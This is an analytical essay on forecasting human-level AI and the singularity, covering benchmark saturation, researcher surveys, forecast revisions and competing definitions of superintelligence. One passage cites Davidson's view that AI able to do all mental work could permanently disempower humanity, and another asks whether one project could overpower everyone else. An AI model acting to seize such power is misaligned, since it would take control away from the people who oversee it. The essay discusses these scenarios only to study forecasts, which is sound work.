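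FrontierMath Tier 4 tests a very different skill, solving research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors in the test and reduced the tier to 43 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on this version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Because the problems changed, the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot plausibly account for most of the increase of more than 90 percentage points.

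On both tests, models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores within 14 months, compared with half a century for chess. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Chess ratings cover everyone from beginners to the world champion and have no upper limit. A set of 43 problems of roughly similar difficulty covers a much narrower range, so a modest improvement could let a model solve most of them. Once a model has solved them all, the test also can't measure how much better the next model is.

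As in chess, success on these tests is also clearly defined, because a FrontierMath problem has a definite answer and an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle has a definite goal. Developers can therefore give models a great deal of practice on similar problems and reward them automatically. The score alone is not enough to tell whether this training has produced a broad ability to reason or something closer to Google's maps, which were very useful for one purpose.

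### How language models play chess

Unlike Deep Blue, general language models can do many things, but for a long time they played chess badly. In August 2025 the data-science website Kaggle held a tournament in which eight of them played without help from a chess program. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, commented on the match and estimated o3's rating at about 1,200 and Grok's at about 800.

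A player of Kasparov's strength is favoured by about 10,000 to one over an opponent rated 1,200. Yet o3 could write computer programs, summarise legal documents, discuss poetry and explain why a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. Deep Blue could do none of these things. A program that could only play chess became champion, and the programs that could discuss poetry arrived a quarter of a century later and played like amateurs. Hofstadter had expected the first unbeatable chess player to be a program with wide interests.

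In February 2026, two newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led Kaggle's chess ratings for language models. A future model might well beat every human without any help, and so match Hofstadter's description quite closely. Even then, its chess would add little to what people already knew about its general ability, because machines have played chess at champion level without general ability and have had a good deal of general ability without playing chess well.

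The result also depends on which tools the model may use. A language model that can run software could download Stockfish and beat anyone, just as a person could. Kaggle did not allow this because it wanted to test the model's own reasoning. For most practical purposes, including AI research, being able to find and use the right program would be at least as valuable.

### One model and many tests

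The strongest reason to treat the results of 2026 differently from Deep Blue's is that the same model passes many different kinds of test. Deep Blue could not have attempted a single FrontierMath problem, and AlphaZero would have needed a new network for each new game. Astra scored near-perfectly in both research mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, and it could also write software and operate ordinary computer programs. A shared ability is a simpler explanation than a separate trick for every test, since its developers would have had to find an implausible number of tricks. A shared ability would also mean that a score on one test helps predict scores on others, as it does in people.

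To see how strong this argument could be, suppose that a narrow system has a 5% chance of passing a test its developers did not prepare it for, and a general system has a 60% chance. One pass favours the general system by 12 to 1, and three passes on unrelated tests favour it by 12³, or 1,728, to 1. But if the developers prepared the system for all three tests, a collection of narrow skills might pass as often as a general ability would, in which case the three passes would not be evidence for either.

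MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow programs of its day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Its abilities would also appear to rise together, because extra hardware would improve many of the programs at once. Correlated scores are therefore not enough to establish general ability. MIRI also required that the system be able to apply what it had learned in one field to another. Language models do this to some extent, since they can often follow instructions for tasks that were not in their training. But their training covers so much that it is hard to tell how far this skill extends.

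Astra's lower scores for work with ordinary software are not directly comparable with its scores in mathematics, but they give some reason to doubt that success with exact problems carries over fully to untidy ones. Simon and Newell's hopes for chess failed because skill at chess did not carry over in this way. Unlike skill at chess, though, a language model's skill at programming and mathematics can help its developers build the next model. As its scores rise, it might therefore contribute more to AI research. A forecaster who relied on the scores would have to measure how closely they track that contribution. One way would be to give each new model research problems that nobody had written down when its training ended, and record how much time its answers saved the researchers who posed them.

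## How far the choice of definition moves the forecast date

Forecasters who give different dates for human-level AI may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may be predicting different events. Asking the same people about several definitions helps to distinguish these explanations. AI Impacts did this in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, where one change of wording moved the forecast date by 69 years.

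### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers to two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One asked about HLMI, meaning machines that do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked about the full automation of labour, which is reached when, for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

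The 1,714 researchers who answered about tasks gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047. The 774 who answered about occupations gave an even chance of full automation by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the new dates, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round.

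| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The definitions alone can't explain these gaps. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views on average. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and did not know its cause, but suggested several possibilities.

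- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
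- Respondents may have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.
- They may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

It is easy to misread the full-automation estimate as a forecast of adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded.

The assumption about disruption probably explains only part of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original method on the 2023 answers and found an 80% chance of HLMI and a 50% chance of full automation by 2110. For disruption alone to explain this difference, researchers would have to believe there was a three-in-eight chance (1 − 50/80) of a disaster that stopped automation altogether. Even then, the chance of full automation would reach 20% in about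 2037, when the chance of HLMI reached 32%. The date implied by the answers is 2051. AI Impacts could test the effect of the examples more directly by leaving them out for half of the respondents.

The two dates come from averaging the answers of random groups of different sizes, so no single researcher need have expected the gap between them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, took the dates at face value and asked whether researchers really expected to have AI that did everything better than people, including AI research, and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

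### Years and probabilities

The surveys also asked each question in two forms. Half of the researchers named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups read the same definition, but in 2023 the researchers who named years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

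On these figures, AI Impacts would have reported about 2040 if it had asked respondents only for years, and about 2057 if it had asked only for probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives equal weight to both ways of asking. Grace and colleagues did not know which was more accurate.

The method of combining the answers also affects the forecast date. Grace and colleagues took the mean of all the researchers' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median, though he had very little confidence that a median was better than a mean.

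| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's choices move the headline date from 2047 to 2073 using the same survey answers. They also move the 80% date from 2843 for occupations to 2103 for the combined question, because a median gives less weight to extreme opinions. On occupations, one large group of researchers thought full automation by 2100 almost impossible and another thought it almost certain, so few of them held the view given by the mean. Adamczewski also found that people had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the date for occupations, so someone who knows the survey only from headlines has probably seen the date for tasks.

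Researchers still disagreed widely when they used the same definition of HLMI and answered the same form of question. Among those who named a year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was 20 years away. The 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50, so the middle 70% of answers covered 43 years.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of AGI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

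| Kind of test | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type used for the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour Turing test with expert judges, including images and audio |
| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% on questions that need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | An average of 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
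| Technical skill | A 75th-percentile score in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

In July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900). This gap of just over four years reflects a real difference in difficulty, unlike most of the gap between tasks and occupations. But the forecasters may not be the same people, so a little of the gap may come from differences between the two groups.

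A system has to pass all four tests, so each forecast depends on whichever test is passed last. If that is the model car test, the 2032 date is mainly a forecast about robotics, and a laboratory could automate its AI research years earlier with software that had never controlled a robot arm. A system could also explore every room of a video game and still be a poor researcher, so neither date is a direct forecast of when an intelligence explosion will start.

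The forecasts have also shifted over time by much more than the four years that separate the two definitions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait had fallen from 50 years to five as of 2025, even for questions that include robotics.

### How one forecaster's date moves

Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, has changed his forecast several times while keeping the same milestones. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that his median forecast for an automated coder, which could replace a company's whole programming staff, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

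One of his four reasons for the change was that he had lowered the task length he expected an automated coder to manage with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. The update also put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, and with faster growth every threshold is reached sooner.

If the doubling time stays constant, cutting the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or 6 to 7 months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the lower requirement would explain a little over a third of the change. It would explain less if each doubling came faster than the one before.

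Kokotajlo kept the same definition of an automated coder but changed his mind about which test result would indicate that one had arrived. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were unsure what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They added two other ways to estimate the date, company revenue and coding uplift, and preferred uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a developer's software engineers.

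A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach a required speed-up by extrapolating the amount by which the current speed-up exceeds 1. Suppose AI now lets engineers work 1.5 times as fast, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. After three doublings, or 18 months, the extra is 4 and engineers work five times as fast. A forecaster who requires a ninefold speed-up has to wait only one more doubling, or six months. If the extra doubled every four years, the stricter requirement would add four years.

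The forecast moved again in November 2026, this time for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can do all the mental work in AI research. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

They changed their forecasts because of a METR report about the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That put Anthropic five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

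Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report to protect its own research, so outsiders could not check it. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report was "missing too much". METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, so its measure may not apply to the less clearly defined parts of AI research.

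Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He and the AI Futures Project were forecasting the same milestone after the same report, so their fairly small disagreement was about AI rather than the definition. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

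Deployment can move a single forecaster's date further than any of these changes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long it would take after that for AI actually to do half of such jobs, and gives a 50% chance that the delay would be under ten years. Forecasting use instead of ability could therefore move his date from the mid-2030s to the mid-2040s. (The two medians do not simply add up, but the sum gives an idea of the size.)

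### Comparing groups of forecasters

Published medians from different groups cover a much longer period than Kokotajlo's revisions.

| Group | When they answered | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | The same for every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
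| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition uses professionals' performance in 2025 as the standard, so better tools for human workers would not raise it.

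HLMI is even more demanding than this definition in most respects, because it includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires AI to be cheaper than people. A system that met the HLMI definition would almost certainly meet the institute's too, once a company put it on sale. The institute's date should therefore be the earlier one, but it is eight years later than the AI Impacts date, so the two groups disagree more than the eight-year gap suggests.

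Part of the eight years could come from the rest of the institute's question. Panel members forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it did. An earlier report from the panel had presented the answers to a similar question as a plain probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say a rapid scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030, which is different from a 23% chance of the scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, recorded in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

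The 2050 forecast applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and experts gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, they put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and reaches 50% only in about 2057, assuming that the medians can be combined as if one person had given them. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047.

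A footnote in the same publication describes AGI even more strictly, as AI that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Any panel members who had this in mind would have given later dates than they would have under the main definition.

Alexander's definition is closer to the institute's than HLMI is, yet his median is 16 years earlier. His definition requires AI to be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, whereas the institute's requires 90th-percentile performance in every non-physical occupation, so the definitions still explain part of the difference. How much is hard to say, because the last tenth of the jobs could take months or decades.

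The panel also forecast when AI would complete software tasks of at least eight hours with 80% success on METR's test, a more precisely defined event. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the general public by 2037. In May 2026, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. At the doubling time the AI Futures Project used, AI would reach eight hours about six months later. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply, or not have followed it closely. Either way, they disagreed with the AI Futures Project about the future of AI, not about the meaning of AGI.

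### How much the wording explains

The AI Futures Project's 2027 and the AI Impacts survey's 2042 are 15 years apart, partly because they use different milestones. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave an even chance that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, or by about 2042. By their estimates, using AI research as the threshold instead of all human tasks (HLMI) brings the date forward by about five years. The real shift is probably smaller, because writing one good paper is easier than replacing a company's whole research staff.

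That leaves a gap of at least ten years, some of which may come from the two groups answering almost two years apart. The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. At that rate, it would have reached about 2032 by November 2026, closing most of the gap. But it moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, so it may not have kept up that pace. Only a new survey could show how much of the gap comes from the groups answering at different times.

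The forecast date also depends on who answers the survey. Portfolio reports that only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. These staff may know more about recent progress than other researchers, but they also have commercial reasons to be optimistic.

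Some evidence suggests that the researchers were too cautious. In 2023, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof is correct, the forecast for this task was more than 20 years too late. This is only one of 39 tasks, and AI may progress much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

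A small survey that Cybernews ran in October 2026 used a looser definition and got much earlier dates. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. About two-thirds therefore expected it by 2031, at least 11 years before the AI Impacts median for HLMI.

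With so few respondents, the 22.3% could easily be off by eight percentage points either way, even if Cybernews had chosen the respondents at random. A slightly larger share, 26.2%, thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. At least a few of the researchers must therefore have believed AI could do this without being AGI, as people who place the starting threshold at AI research would expect.

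### From human level to far above it

Several surveys have asked how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites their median date for human-level AI as 2040 to 2050. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

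AI Impacts measured time from HLMI, using its own stricter definition, and asked two related questions. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Event after HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
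| AI is vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI is vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

(Grace and colleagues give the longer period for the question about vastly better AI as 20 years in one place and 30 in another.)

Müller and Bostrom's respondents were more confident that AI would get far above human level within 30 years, even though their starting point was much lower. As with the Forecasting Research Institute's date, the definitions alone would predict the opposite. The difference may come from who answered, since many of the respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI.

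AI Impacts also asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI does nearly all research and development. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of researchers in the 2016 survey thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier.

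Their 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years is far from some warnings made in late 2026. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what one reading of the evidence implies, not giving a median forecast. Two people who agree on the date of human-level AI could still differ by decades on the date of the singularity if one expects a takeoff of one year and the other expects 30.

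### Reading a published date

The Forecasting Research Institute found that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that a system met the institute's definition of AGI. Conditional on that happening, the median date was 2050. The headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the definition, the condition and the date of the answers. Comparing this forecast with another requires all three, since each could move the result by several years.

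The AI Impacts date of 2042 needs the same qualifications. It assumes that science continues without major disruption, refers to tasks rather than occupations, and comes from answers given in December 2024. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the probability curve, such as the years for a 20% and an 80% chance, because a single median doesn't show how unsure people are. In the 2023 survey, for example, the middle half of researchers' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

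## How far above present human ability the endpoint should be set

Forecasters rarely say how far above human ability an intelligence explosion has to go before it counts as a singularity. For instance, the researchers who told AI Impacts when AI would be vastly better than people each had to decide what "vastly" meant. This choice can move the date of the singularity by a couple of years or by decades, depending on how fast AI improves after takeoff begins.

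### Why human level is too low

If a forecaster expects the intelligence explosion to start when machines match people, and also dates the singularity to that point, the takeoff has zero length, whatever the machines do afterwards. To give it a length, the forecaster has to set the start below human level or the endpoint above it.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the period from when AI could automate 20% of the world's mental work to when it could automate all of it, so it ends roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. This definition is sensible for studying how suddenly AI will affect the economy, but it leaves out everything above human level, which is what distinguishes a singularity from the arrival of human-level AI. Davidson knew of no "very principled" way to choose either end.

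An endpoint only slightly above human level would be hard to recognise. The physicist Anthony Aguirre pointed out in Keep the Future Human that people differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single human level. A forecaster can avoid this problem by comparing machines with the best human, but small differences in scores are unreliable. If a machine answers 93 out of 100 questions correctly and the best human answers 90, the difference could easily be luck, because chance typically moves such scores by about three questions.

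The score of the best human also depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9. On an IQ scale, these scores are roughly 138, 158 and 173. A machine that beat the best of 100 people by ten points would still score below the best of 10,000. An endpoint has to be far enough above human level that recruiting better people would not reverse the result.

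The test must be able to measure ability at the chosen endpoint, which rules out tests like FrontierMath Tier 4, where machines already score close to full marks. Measuring a higher endpoint requires either a quantity with no maximum, such as how quickly a machine finishes a job, or problems that people cannot solve but whose solutions they can check.

One strong argument supports Davidson's choice. He thought that by the time AI could do all mental work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. Anyone mainly concerned with keeping control of AI should therefore forecast that point rather than a higher one. However, reaching that point would not be a singularity if improvement stopped there.

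### Which year's humans

"Above human level" has a stable meaning only if the humans stay the same, so Chalmers used current human standards and counted people with brain implants as artificial, which lets them qualify as AI+. He was less definite about people enhanced only by biological means, such as drugs or altered genes. He expected enhanced brains to be at best the first stage of an explosion, because their biological core would limit their speed and perhaps their design.

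His rule, written in 2010, also covers people whose minds extend into the technology around them. A mathematician who works with a language model of 2026 might therefore count as an AI+ if the two together are more intelligent than anyone was in 2010. Few people would say this meant that AI had surpassed humanity. To avoid the problem, a baseline needs to specify the tools as well as the year.

Bostrom's baseline is a representative adult with present-day information sources and technological aids. His *civilization baseline* matches the combined intellectual capability of all present humanity, and *strong superintelligence* is a level above that. Davidson instead used a fixed set of mental tasks, each weighted by its economic value in 2020. His list will become less relevant as people stop doing some of those tasks and take up new ones, some of which AI will create.

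### Hanson's objection to a flat baseline

Bostrom drew the human and civilization baselines as horizontal lines on a graph, and a machine's ability as a curve rising through them. Hanson objected to the flat lines in a review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Because the technological aids available to people include all the software for sale anywhere in the world, he inferred that the lines could stay flat only if the leading project kept its discoveries to itself and everybody else's tools hardly improved in the meantime.

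Hanson could not see how one small project could improve so much faster than everyone else. The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate. If better software makes it easier to write more software, outsiders benefit almost as much as the project does. The project could keep its work secret, but it would then lose the revenue it needs to grow.

He compared the idea of a lone superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. If this person had heard that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal, they might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. The comparison is weaker for software, because a company can copy a finished program onto thousands of computers in a day, which it can't do with a steelworks. But creating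 the program may still take a lot of separate work.

To see when the flat line matters, suppose one project's system starts with a thousandth of the rest of the world's ability and doubles in ability every year.

| The rest of the world doubles its ability | System passes the world's starting level | System passes the world as it is by then |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 years | 10 years |
| Every 15 years | 10 years | 10.7 years |
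| Every 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Every year | 10 years | Never |

Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy at fifteen years. A flat baseline is a good approximation if outsiders improve only that fast, but a very bad one if they are using AI nearly as good as the project's.

The competitive measure in the last column shows whether one project could overpower everybody else, and Hanson was right that a flat line cannot show this. The fixed measure shows whether machines can do what present humanity cannot. In the bottom row, no project ever gets ahead, but the world becomes a thousand times as capable in ten years. That could well be a singularity, and only the fixed measure would detect it.

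A fixed endpoint has the opposite weakness, because AI could reach it without an intelligence explosion. Crossover, the point at which a system does most of the work of improving itself, moves upwards as outside researchers get better tools, because the system then has to contribute more to reach it. Strong superintelligence stays fixed if it is defined relative to humanity in a particular year, so after decades of ordinary shared progress a system could pass it before reaching crossover. The definition in Chalmers's later reply excludes this case, because it requires a rapid rise in which each generation of systems creates the next.

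### The candidate endpoints

The lowest candidate for the endpoint is Chalmers's AI+, which is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Any margin is enough, so luck and the choice of human competitors could decide whether a machine qualifies.

Full automation of mental work is easier to define because it refers to particular tasks. Davidson's "cognitive tasks" include everything that people could do remotely and the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's understanding of what is under the sink. AI can "readily automate" a task if employers who made it a priority could profitably adapt their work to use AI within a year, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. He started at 20% of these tasks because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5%, and because by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.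 On his figures, 20% is worth about $10 trillion a year, since roughly half of the world's $100 trillion of output pays for labour.

His estimate of how long this takeoff would last depended on *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its software. He guessed that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of tasks. In his best-guess scenario, human investment alone would close the gap in about 12 years, and help from AI would cut this to about five. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median was about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

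He also guessed that AI would take less than a year to go from there to superintelligence, by which he meant AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. His main reason was that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and AI that could do all mental work would increase research effort more than tenfold. If ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, there would be ten doublings in a year. Diminishing returns would reduce this number, perhaps by a lot. If his guess is right, moving the endpoint from human level to superintelligence lengthens a three-year takeoff by less than a third.

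Davidson acknowledged that the percentage of tasks AI could automate would be hard to measure. In 2023 he inferred that the percentage was below 1% from estimates that put AI's market value between $10 billion and $100 billion. He considered measuring takeoff by economic growth instead, for example by its rise from 5% to 30% a year. Growth is easy to measure, but it could lag far behind what AI can do.

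Bostrom's civilization baseline is much higher than AI+, but humanity as a whole has no test score to compare a system with. An observer could instead compare the system's yearly output of proofs, software and scientific discoveries with the world's output in some past year. The guide to his chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, places strong superintelligence after the civilization baseline but doesn't give the distance between them, so an observer would not know how much more output to look for.

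*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of *AI 2027*, defines *artificial superintelligence* using the gap between the best human professional and the median one. At every mental task, the machine must exceed the best professional by twice that gap, measured in doublings of productivity. If the best professional in a field is *k* times as productive as the median, the machine must be *k*² times as productive as the best. That is 9 times the best and 27 times the median when *k* is 3, and 100 times the best and 1,000 times the median when *k* is 10.

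This definition is easier to apply than Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, because employers can observe the difference between ordinary and outstanding workers. But the result depends heavily on *k*. In fields where the best researchers are a hundred times as productive as the median, a machine must be 10,000 times as productive as the best. At noughts and crosses, most practised players play perfectly, so *k* is 1 and a machine qualifies by drawing with them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later relaxed "every" task to "virtually all".

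Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast several milestones, assuming that a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training did not increase.

| Endpoint | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
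| Vastly better than the best human at every mental task | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

Choosing the last endpoint instead of the first delays the median by only nine months, but it moves the late end of the range by more than 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers working without AI would need about 19 years to get from the first milestone to the second and 95 years from the second to the third. They expected AI to make this research 25 times as fast at the first milestone, 250 times at the second and 2,000 times at the third. If AI sped up the research much less than that, the remaining work would still take decades after machines first matched the best researchers.

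In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre sets the endpoint at superintelligence, which outperforms collective human expertise. "Full" AGI, a lower level, already has the abilities that a large group of top experts would have if they were combined into one mind. As a minimum for superintelligence, he suggests picturing many AGIs, each well above the top human expert, working closely together at 100 times human speed.

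Aguirre counted speed as one way of outperforming people, whereas Chalmers did not count it as intelligence. A data centre full of fast machines, each only a little better than the best expert, might therefore meet Aguirre's definition even if no single machine was more than an AI+. An observer could confirm that Aguirre's endpoint had been reached if the machines produced results that the world's experts, working together, had tried and failed to produce.

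Kurzweil's endpoint is the furthest above present human ability. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the date at 2045, when he expected machines to have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. He expected machines to overtake the brains by the early 2030s, so an endpoint at parity with humanity would make the date more than a decade earlier. His endpoint is in one respect the easiest to observe, because anyone with sales figures for chips could estimate the world's computing power. But that computing power would not be evidence of superintelligence if nobody had found software that could use it.

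Most of these writers did not describe a test, so the last column of the table suggests the most direct one.

| Endpoint | Standard of comparison | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | A machine that beats the best person in every field |
| All mental work (Davidson) | Professionals doing the tasks of 2020 | AI that employers could use for every task within a year |
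| Civilization baseline (Bostrom) | All present humanity | One system that matches the world's output in a past year |
| Strong superintelligence (Bostrom) | All present humanity | Output well above the civilization baseline |
| Artificial superintelligence (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | The gap between the median and best professional | Productivity *k*² times that of the best |
| Superintelligence (Keep the Future Human) | Collective human expertise | Results that no group of experts could produce |
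| Singularity of 2045 (Kurzweil) | The computing power of all human brains | The world's total computing power |

### When the choice matters

How much the choice of endpoint changes the forecast date depends on whether growth accelerates. Suppose a takeoff starts at human level, the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and two forecasters disagree only about the endpoint. One sets it at twice human level, which takes one doubling, and the other at about a thousand times human level, which takes ten (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

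| Length of each doubling | Twice the starting level | About 1,000 times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 times the last | 12 months | 40 months | 28 months |
| The same as the last | 12 months | 120 months | 9 years |
| 1.2 times the last | 12 months | 312 months | 25 years |

The choice of endpoint matters most when growth does not accelerate. If each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, as happens when *r* is 2, the forecasters' dates are a little over two years apart. A third forecaster who set the endpoint at a million times the starting level, or 20 doublings, would have to wait only about five weeks more. If every doubling takes 12 months, the last ten of those 20 doublings add ten years.

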